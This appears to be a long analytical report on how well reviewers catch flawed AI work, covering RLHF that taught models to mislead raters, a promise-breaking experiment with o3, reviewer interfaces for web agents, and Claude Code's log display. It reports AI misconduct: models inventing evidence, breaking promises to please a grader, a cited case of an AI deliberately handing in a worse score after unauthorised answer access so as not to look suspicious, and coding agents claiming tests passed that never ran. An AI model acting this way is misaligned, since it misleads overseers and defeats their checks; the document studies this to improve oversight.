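Suppose an AI does sound work on 50% of its tasks and leaves a visible flaw, such as a table with gaps, on 40%. On the other 10% it leaves a hidden flaw, such as invented numbers where the gaps would be, which reviewers could find only by checking the sources. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound work, 10% of the work with visible flaws and 95% of the work with hidden flaws, because invented numbers are tidier than real ones. After each round, the developer trains the next version to imitate the approved outputs, so each kind of output becomes more or less common depending on its approval rate.

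| Rounds | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Approved | Flawed outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 59% | 73% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 18% | 90% | 9% |
| 10 | 74% | 0% | 26% | 91% | 5% |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 5% |

The first two rounds improve the work a great deal. After that, the share of sound work falls back to half, because reviewers approve work with hidden flaws slightly more often than sound work and the effect compounds each round. The approval rate keeps rising meanwhile. If reviewers approved both equally often, the share of work with hidden flaws would still rise from 10% to 17% as visibly flawed work disappeared, and then stay there.

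The reviewers' hit rate falls from 73% to 5% although their skill does not change. Their false alarm rate stays at 10%, so by the end they reject a larger share of sound work than of flawed work, and d' has fallen from 1.9 to −0.4. A company that tested its reviewers only on outputs from before the training would badly overestimate how well they detect flaws afterwards. Real training methods differ from this one, and an AI can develop new kinds of flaw, so the number of rounds has no significance.

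### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known experiment on this effect is now dated, because it used small models from 2023. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers using this method collect people's ratings, train a "reward model" to predict them, and then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

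In the reading task, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to reading questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot had written 2.4 simple tests on average.

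| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

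Greater trust alone cannot explain that result. About half of the answers were right, and raters who had only become more trusting would have approved more of those too. But approval rose by 6 points overall and by 24 points for wrong answers, so it must have fallen by roughly 12 points for right answers. The raters had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was not because they made less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and after training they spent slightly more time and ran more tests on the programs.

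The trained AI's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. One rater accepted a wrong program from the trained AI that passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, but rejected the untrained AI's program for the same problem, which passed 58%. The trained programs also had more tangled logic and fewer of the careless errors that raters looked for first. In the reading task, the trained AI invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself.

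### The reward model never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the reading passages were cut off after about 480 tokens during training, less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model got no passage at all. Training under these conditions can only teach an AI to sound correct.

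Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the AI and the reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people. They note that the AI could write at most 384 tokens in the programming setting, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to follow.

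The 2024 ratings are still good evidence that people with three minutes accept polished wrong answers, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. The critics agree that the general danger is real, and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

### Too little time or too little evidence

The human raters had too little time, and the reward model had too little evidence. In three minutes, an average reader gets through about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage. Nobody appears to have varied time and evidence separately in a training experiment with human raters, but two results suggest that the missing evidence did more harm. One is the rerun with full passages. In the other, Wen and colleagues also trained the AI on true correctness and then had people judge it under the same time limits. The AI was correct more often, and it misled raters far less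 often when it was wrong.

In the thirty-round example, access to the sources changes the result of training even if reviewers rarely have time to open them. Suppose they open the sources for one output in ten, chosen at random, and always recognise invented numbers in those outputs. They then approve 85.5% of outputs with hidden flaws instead of 95%, just below the 90% approval rate for sound work. Over thirty rounds, the share of outputs with a hidden flaw falls to 4%. Without the sources, reviewers cannot find these flaws, and the share rises to 50%.

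This depends on the checks being unpredictable, so a lack of time does lasting harm when reviewers all save time in the same way. The students in the programming task could have run any test, but most wrote a few simple ones, so a program that handled simple cases was fairly likely to pass.

### AI that acts on beliefs about its grader

In the 2024 experiment, training favoured whatever scored well, so the AI did not have to reason about who was judging it. Newer models can reason about the grader, the person or program that scores their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning affects the models' behaviour. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

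The researchers trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One set described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and a company leadership that wants honesty. Another set swapped the two preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

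| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader wants completion | Broke the promise, grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the model kept its word late in training depended largely on what it predicted the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the influence of the grader's preference also grew during training. The relative weight of users' and company leaders' preferences changed little.

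The grader in these documents was a program, so the experiment does not show that o3 had learned to exploit hurried people. The method also has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users, and the model still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tasks. They attributed this mainly to how that model was trained.

The result still matters when reviewers see only part of the work. An AI that acts on its beliefs about the grader could change its behaviour as soon as it learned that reviewers see only a summary, without further rounds of selection. Its good behaviour under close review would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when reviewers see less. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos, after gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect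 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### The case for showing the reviewer less

Showing a reviewer more information also gives an AI more ways to influence them. This worry shaped Paul Christiano's work on amplification, an early proposal for scalable oversight. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving those parts to AI assistants. Developers train a new AI to imitate the combined result, then repeat the process with the new AI as the assistant.

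In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages, such as a threat or a misleading philosophical argument, that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. He proposes preventing attacks by splitting every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack that would work on a person.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only items from a fixed, finite set and can pass other material along without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10^30 probably unsafe. Saunders converts these sizes to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, or 6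 and 24 pixels of a coarse grey image.

If the set of possible inputs is finite, developers can, in principle, examine the overseer's response to every one. At a minute each, 10^8 inputs would take about 900 years of full-time work, which a thousand people could finish within a year. Checking 10^30 inputs would be impossible. But Saunders points out that if a table can hold all of a person's responses, the table could replace the person, so the method can do only what a large collection of lookup tables could do.

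Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that too much is lost when an overseer sees only fragments. Translators draw on knowledge that they cannot put into words and can use only when they see a whole sentence. Understanding what a user wants may depend on similar knowledge. If so, an overseer who sees fragments will take requests too literally without noticing. Christiano had proposed letting the system learn such things from outside experts. Wei Dai objects that the experts would face the same problem, since large pieces could corrupt them too and small pieces would again leave out what matters.

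In the discussion below that post, Christiano separates incompetence from disloyalty. If an AI told to make money hacks a bank because it misjudged its user's morals, he counts that as a mistake a competent system could probably avoid. He most wants to rule out an AI that hides the hack to escape correction. His answer is reasonable for a system that can still be corrected, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and that is harder for a reviewer who sees little of what the AI did.

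The manager with the half-page summary also differs from a low-bandwidth overseer in Christiano's sense. His scheme uses many small views that are meant to together cover everything relevant to the question, while the manager has only one small view and nobody looks at the rest of the relevant material.

### How much persuasion does a narrow channel remove?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that wide channels are dangerous. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. AI moved opinions further than any group of human persuaders, including elite debaters who had practised against the AI.

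Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Limiting how much the AI could say cut the number of claims it made by about two thirds, but reduced its persuasive effect by less than a third, from roughly 14 points to 10. A limited conversation still contained about 350 words from the AI, many times what Christiano thought safe, so the experiment cannot test his proposal. The limit also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points.

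Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If reviewers respond to an AI's defence of its own work in the same way, a longer defence will raise the criterion and leave d' unchanged. But policy opinions have no right answer, and these participants had no source to check, so it is uncertain whether reviewers would respond as they did. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, but that is too late to help a reviewer whose approval takes effect the same day.

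The AI persuades through the text it writes, so a reviewer can have wide access to sources, such as the suppliers' invoices, while reading very little of the AI's own argument. Some risk of persuasion remains, because someone could plant a misleading message in a source.

### When a check is worth its time

Access to the sources helps only if someone spends time on them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how much time they should spend. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

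Suppose a share q of drafts has a flaw, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find a flaw that is there. If the reviewer searches steadily, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A flaw costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. Another minute of checking pays for itself until the chance that the draft still has an undiscovered flaw has fallen to

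q† = κ / (c − R)

The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(q/q†), or zero if q is below q†. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on a draft when 30% of drafts are flawed, 9 minutes when 5% are, and none when fewer than 0.85% are.

In this model, a better AI reduces the time spent on review but not the share of flawed drafts that get through. As long as checking is worthwhile, the reviewer stops at the point where 0.85% of drafts go out with a flaw, however many had one to begin with. Making flaws easier to find lowers that figure, while training on a narrow view raises it, because the flaws that remain are the ones reviewers are slow to find. If κ doubles to 10 minutes, a reviewer facing 5% flawed drafts should spend 11 minutes instead of 9 and will still let through twice as many flaws. For a flaw outside the view, κ is infinite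 and no amount of checking is worthwhile.

Skipping the check is sensible only if someone knows that q is low. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, auditors would have to examine 352 drafts and find nothing wrong. They would need the full record, since if they saw only what reviewers usually see, they would count drafts with hidden flaws as sound.

Lijo tested parts of the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures. Some briefs had one planted error. Each lookup showed the reviewer one line of a company's accounts. In the instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The table shows the minutes gained per brief compared with no check, calculated from those rates.

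| Briefs with an error | One lookup | Three lookups | Nine lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | −6 | −21 |
| 2% | +1 | −3 | −15 |
| 5% | +7 | +5 | +3 |
| 10% | +16 | +20 | +33 |

Skipping the check is best when fewer than about 1.6% of briefs have an error, a single lookup is best between about 1.6% and 6%, and a full check is best above that. These boundaries are rough because each catch rate is based on only 25 flawed briefs.

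When the AI reviewer could choose how much to check, it looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. It switched from nothing to everything near the error rate at which a full check becomes worthwhile. But it relied on the error rate it was given. When Lijo told it that 3% of briefs had an error and the true figure was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong, compared with none when it had the correct figure. Warning it that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it mentioned the warning and then checked nothing.

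Lijo states that the test is not direct evidence about people. The AI had the costs in its instructions and did the arithmetic, whereas a manager rarely knows the error rate or the cost of a mistake. Whenever the AI looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, but a tired person can look at a wrong figure and miss it. The test also could not have detected the low-prevalence effect, because it included no flawed briefs at the 2% rate and only one at 5%. Lijo planted the errors without regard to where the reviewer would look, so they were easier to catch than flaws that have survived training on a reviewer's approval.

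## Records of a web-browsing agent: three studies of reviewers

An AI agent that works in a web browser can log its steps, so a reviewer can in principle look up how it reached an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use such logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source system from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Users can edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser while it works and approve consequential actions. Afterwards, they are meant to check the answer by tracing the agent's actions, a step called answer verification in *Magentic-UI* (2025).

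### Pizza, tuna recipes and aquarium tickets

Magentic-UI's trace starts with the task and the plan. It then describes every action in text, with a summary for each group of actions, and ends with a final answer. A second panel shows the browser live and keeps screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens its screenshot.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people who use such agents expect to do other things while they wait. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

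| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family saves with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

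Some participants saw a problem but could not fix it, so the ten wrong results were not all unnoticed errors. The study also had no set of sound outputs on which to count false alarms, so it gives no d'. It is better evidence of the kinds of error that people miss. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart held two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

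Participants called the trace verbose and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result or opened the trace only when something in the result seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Even a simple question can produce a log that few people would read. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was given a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which an average reader would need half an hour to read.

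### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes in the order the agent took them.
- **Citation** was a short text that justified the answer and outlined the process.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

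Participants could click part of a summary to open screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and the full trace stayed available beside the summary. They used each kind of summary to judge three finished answers, two wrong and one right. For each answer, they could reply that it was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they had insufficient information. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

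| View | Verdicts correct on wrong answers | Verdicts correct on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

Each view came with its own questions, which may partly explain why Specification looks clearly best. With only two wrong answers per view, one obscure question can make a view look worse. One wrong answer under Flowchart linked to the wrong version of the dog genome, and most people could not tell that link from the right one by looking at it. One under Specification was that no gym within 200 metres of a New York park offers classes before 7 am, which sounds doubtful straight away. To solve this problem, the researchers would have had to show the same questions in all three views, because adding participants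 would not have helped.

Replies of "insufficient information" also make the figures harder to interpret. The researchers realised during the study that this was a reasonable reply to some questions, and they decided which ones before the analysis. It counted as correct for both wrong answers under Citation, for one of the two under Flowchart and Specification, and for the right answer under Flowchart. So some people in the middle column may have had doubts without finding an error, and some of the 11 in the Flowchart row may not have accepted the right answer.

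Specification also took over two minutes longer per answer. Participants turned to the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation, partly because the Specification checklist showed little of how the agent had proceeded. Some of Specification's advantage may come from that extra reading. On average, participants liked Specification best, but the eight who ranked the views by how well they would support checking put the original trace first.

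### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study tested a new interface that combined the Specification checklist with the trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the trace passage and screenshot that supported it, and further links opened the websites. The study compared this interface with a copy of Magentic-UI's original display that had a magnifying glass added.

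Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced which questions appeared in which interface, so this comparison avoids the second study's main weakness. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely.

Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. We can calculate from the published averages how many errors reviewers caught with the new interface. Each interface had 48 reviews, 24 of them of wrong answers, so 77% means 37 correct verdicts. The results include no case of anyone rejecting a right answer with the new interface, so 24 of the 37 correct verdicts were for right answers, and the other 13 were for wrong answers that reviewers caught.

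The 73% accuracy with the original interface corresponds to 35 correct verdicts. The people who wrongly rejected a right answer averaged 1.50 in confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two people who chose 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale. Reviewers therefore accepted 22 right answers and, again, caught 13 errors. These counts reproduce the published overall averages for time and confidence.

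| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, d' rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, but this could be chance. If two false alarms fell at random among the 48 right answers, both would be on the same interface about half the time.

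With each interface, reviewers caught the error in 13 of 24 reviews of wrong answers, which is also weak evidence about whether one interface works better. With so few reviews, the true hit rates could differ by almost 30 percentage points in either direction. An experiment would need about 140 reviews of wrong answers per interface to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%. It would also need more questions, because this study had only four wrong answers and each person's verdicts are probably correlated.

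Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that participants found errors faster with the new interface. They took 41 seconds less on average when they caught an error, but the 95% interval for that effect includes zero. Across all answers, they were 12 seconds faster.

### Confidence that stopped being useful

The change in confidence may matter more than the change in accuracy. With the original interface, people who accepted a right answer were on average much more confident than people who accepted a wrong one (5.05 against 3.64). An organisation could have sent the least confident approvals to a second reviewer and caught some of the missed errors. With the new interface, the two averages were almost the same (4.71 and 4.82), so choosing approvals by confidence would have worked no better than choosing them at random.

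This result is also shaky. It rests on only 11 missed errors per interface, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence starts just above zero and is the only one of nine in the results that excludes zero. If the interface had changed nothing and the nine intervals were independent, at least one would still exclude zero about a third of the time.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms already set. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with this tool or with an ordinary chat interface that listed source links. Both conditions also included the agent's trace.

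| | Chat interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Time, for correct final answers | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The accuracy figures also measure more than error detection, because participants who spotted an error but could not submit the correct answer were counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report confidence separately for missed errors, so their experiment supports the claim that confidence rose in general, but not the claim that reviewers became as confident in their mistaken approvals as in their correct ones.

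*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in programming. Its 36 participants often missed defects that caused no visible failure, but remained highly confident.

### A reasonable process taken as proof

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Another thought it logical that the agent had visited the organisation's website and looked through its directory of people. Both had judged the agent's plan, but the error was in how the agent carried it out.

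A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because most failed runs have one too. Suppose the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs that end in a right answer and in 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. If half of all answers are wrong, a reviewer who sees a reasonable process should lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 50% to 46%. A process that looks unreasonable should raise it to 80%. This would explain why participants also used the process successfully. One of them, for example, found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a hotel or trail review had children.

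The way a view presents the process could make this mistake more or less likely. Flowchart showed people the sequence of steps and had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers, which fits the explanation, although the unmatched questions could have produced the same result. In the third study, participants cited a reasonable process less often when they wrongly accepted an answer, but one still did so after finding that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

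Explanations seem to have a similar effect outside web browsing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment, with 25 people per condition, in which reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations led people to judge more of an AI's answers correct.

Participants in the third study also tended to check what was easiest. Nine of the twelve verified calculations and four compared the screenshots with the text, but they missed errors in other parts of the process. Checking the arithmetic, for example, can miss that the agent used the wrong ticket prices. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly relied mostly on a few simple tests.

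### Ticks based on the agent's own account

The researchers wrote the checklists by hand to match the agent's trace, including its errors. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed a green tick. This was realistic, since a program that generated the checklist from the trace would often make the same mistake.

The ticks therefore repeated the agent's assessment of its own work but looked like the results of an inspection. In the terms of the first section, they were a garbling of the trace and could add no information to it. Nor were the five ticks independent evidence, because a single false belief of the agent's could produce them all. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. They did not test this by removing the ticks, so the links, the highlights or the assumptions could be responsible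 instead.

Coding agents show how unreliable such accounts can be. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports from more than 5,000 coding sessions with the logs. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. In some reports, the agent also claimed results that nothing in the log supported. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, and a checklist based on its report would mark them as passed, but the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them.

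The links in the new interface should in principle protect against this, because a reviewer can click a tick to see the screenshot behind it. The screenshot comes from the browser rather than the agent's description, so for the pizza order it would have shown two items instead of the three listed in the log. But the reviewer has to open the screenshot and notice the discrepancy. Each answer had several requirements, some with several screenshots, and participants in the second study did not look at every screenshot.

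### Searches the agent never made

A trace lists only what the agent did, so if the agent never opened the right page, that page won't appear in it. The reviewer then has the same difficulty as with a detail that a summary leaves out. The second and third studies used ten wrong answers between them. In three, the agent reported that nothing met the criteria when something did. In a fourth, it named one member of Apple's board where three qualified. Every step in such a trace can be accurate, so a reviewer who confirms each one will still approve the wrong answer.

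Participants were aware of this. One said they were trusting the agent to search completely but could check only whether particular facts were right. Several wanted to use a search engine to confirm that something was really missing, and some wondered whether the agent had overlooked better sources.

HANSEL makes one such gap visible. When an agent answers from memory without consulting a website, the tool has no evidence pages to display, and the reviewer can tell from the empty space that the answer is unsupported. The tool is less useful when the agent visited some relevant pages but missed others, because the evidence then looks normal to the reviewer.

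The list of assumptions in the new interface was also meant to show what the agent had not done, since every assumption implies an alternative that the agent could have tried. Agents can make opposite assumptions in similar situations without either one looking like an error in the trace. For example, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which puts all its prices on one page, but consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to see their price.

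Participants liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But two participants worried that short or empty lists were incomplete. Their worry was reasonable, because a list can include only the assumptions that someone has noticed. In these studies, a researcher who had studied the run identified the assumptions, but a finished product would have to rely on another AI to do this.

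Users can settle some assumptions before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that software developers anticipate failures, configure agents to avoid particular mistakes and revise plans with them in advance. A user who tells the agent where the family lives has one less thing to check later. But nobody can foresee every choice, and some participants in the aquarium task learned that prices changed from day to day only when they saw the results.

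### Reviewers who did the task again

Participants in the third study could use the browser without restriction, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. A person who looks up the ticket prices and adds them up no longer depends on the interface, so a poor display makes them slower but not less accurate. The 13 errors caught with each interface may therefore reflect people's ability to answer the questions more than what either display revealed.

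Zhang and colleagues found that, among reviews that ended in a correct answer, about a quarter of those with the chat interface began with the participant going straight to the browser and starting the task from scratch. Other participants used the trace as instructions and repeated the agent's filters and searches one by one. With HANSEL, nobody started in the browser, and in half of the successful reviews the participant never left the tool. Participants saved time by relying on the pages it selected, which is safe only when those pages include the relevant ones. The tool found 86% of the relevant pages that people had picked by hand from those the agent visited, but it cannot select a page that the agent never visited.

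People who hand over a task to save effort are unlikely to redo it every time to check the result. For this reason, several participants in the third study wanted a quicker way to check, and one admitted that they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. The laboratory hit rate of 54% is therefore probably higher than people would achieve in everyday use. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and as agents improve and errors become rarer, the low-prevalence effect described earlier would lower the hit rate further.

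### A right result from the wrong method

In the studies above, a sensible process made people accept a wrong answer. Passi and Singh describe the reverse, a correct result that hid a faulty process. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off.

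The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the test's accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the numbers. With a different fly, the same procedure could have given a badly wrong result.

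An experiment that counts only final answers would score this output as right, and a reviewer who rejected it because of the method would count as a false alarm. That scoring makes sense when the user wants only a number, such as the price of an aquarium ticket. A scientist also needs to know that the method will work on the next set of data. Langer and colleagues raised this difficulty with defining an error, and it means that the same trace can be optional reading for one reviewer and essential for another.

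In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (leg in the air) or "stance" (leg on the ground). The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, started with a useful check, which was to look at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they do not, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

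This check takes seconds and does not require reading the log. Unlike the green ticks, it compares the data with a fact about flies that Ryo knew independently of the agent, so the agent cannot pass it just by reporting that the analysis went well. But the reviewer must know how flies walk, and someone must have chosen the right plot.

Even this check can miss an error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If an agent passes data from one to the other without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The program still runs without an error, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to compare some of the labels with the video frames they are supposed to describe. Passi and Singh's fieldwork doesn't show how often such errors happen, since it describes a few cases from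 one laboratory.

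## Coding agents: collapsed logs and unread changes

Companies that build agents decide how much of the log users see by default. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in a terminal, a window where developers type commands and read text output. It used to display the name of each file it opened. In early 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.20, which replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files", and had to defend the decision in public.

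### File names or a count

Many developers had used the file names to catch an agent's mistakes early. One, a chief technology officer, explained that an agent working on payments can easily start reading files from an unrelated part of the business that also have "payment" in their names. With the names on screen, a developer could notice this within seconds and redirect the agent. Another commenter called the change an accessibility regression. Screen readers read text aloud, so people who use them would have to listen to a longer log to get the names back.

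The names also helped developers audit what an agent had done. In *Claude Code hid file-access data*, Sawers (2026) argues that such auditing matters more as agents gain authority over whole codebases, and reports that a new open-source monitoring tool appeared after the change.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied on 11 February in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, under the name bcherny. Cherny wrote that the first version could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, but newer ones ran for hours or days, and users often said the output was overwhelming. In the new display, users could press one key to see more detail. Anthropic's staff had used it for over a month before the release, and according to Cherny most users preferred it.

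A reviewer who has the list of file names can count them, so the count adds no information. On its own, it gives almost no evidence of a wrong turn, because an agent can read three files in the wrong folder as easily as in the right one. One developer said that Anthropic might as well show a spinning symbol. But as Cherny pointed out, a long list of names can hide the one edit that a hurried reader needs to see.

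In this dispute, nobody reported how many wrong turns or faulty edits developers caught with either display. Most users preferred the new one, but that does not show that it helped them catch more.

Cherny also argued that the default view could show less as models made fewer mistakes. Lijo's model of checking time supports less checking when errors are rarer, but reviewers would still let more flawed work through if the display made errors slower to find.

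### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic kept the shorter display and changed "verbose mode", a setting that had shown nearly everything. Verbose mode now restored the file names, and pressing Ctrl+O showed the rest. Several developers objected because they still wanted the names in the normal view. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should have given the changed mode a new name.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists an even shorter "focus" view, in which the user sees only Claude's final message. From 10 April, Claude wrote more self-contained summaries in this view. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* reports that in July the screen for following several agents began to show a headline written by a classifier instead of the raw text of each action. Users of these views depend on what an AI includes, so they face the problem of omissions described earlier. Anthropic's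 release notes (2026) for 30 October to 10 November list no return to file names, but this does not establish the current default.

For commands that could do damage, Anthropic instead showed users more. Until 17 April, a command of several lines that began with a comment did not appear in full, so a harmless-looking comment could hide what followed. Since 30 October, users reviewing recently blocked actions cannot approve one that they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short. Since 3 November, the main view has displayed a notice when the automatic safety check gives no answer about an action by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). Previously, it showed nothing.

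### Hidden reasoning

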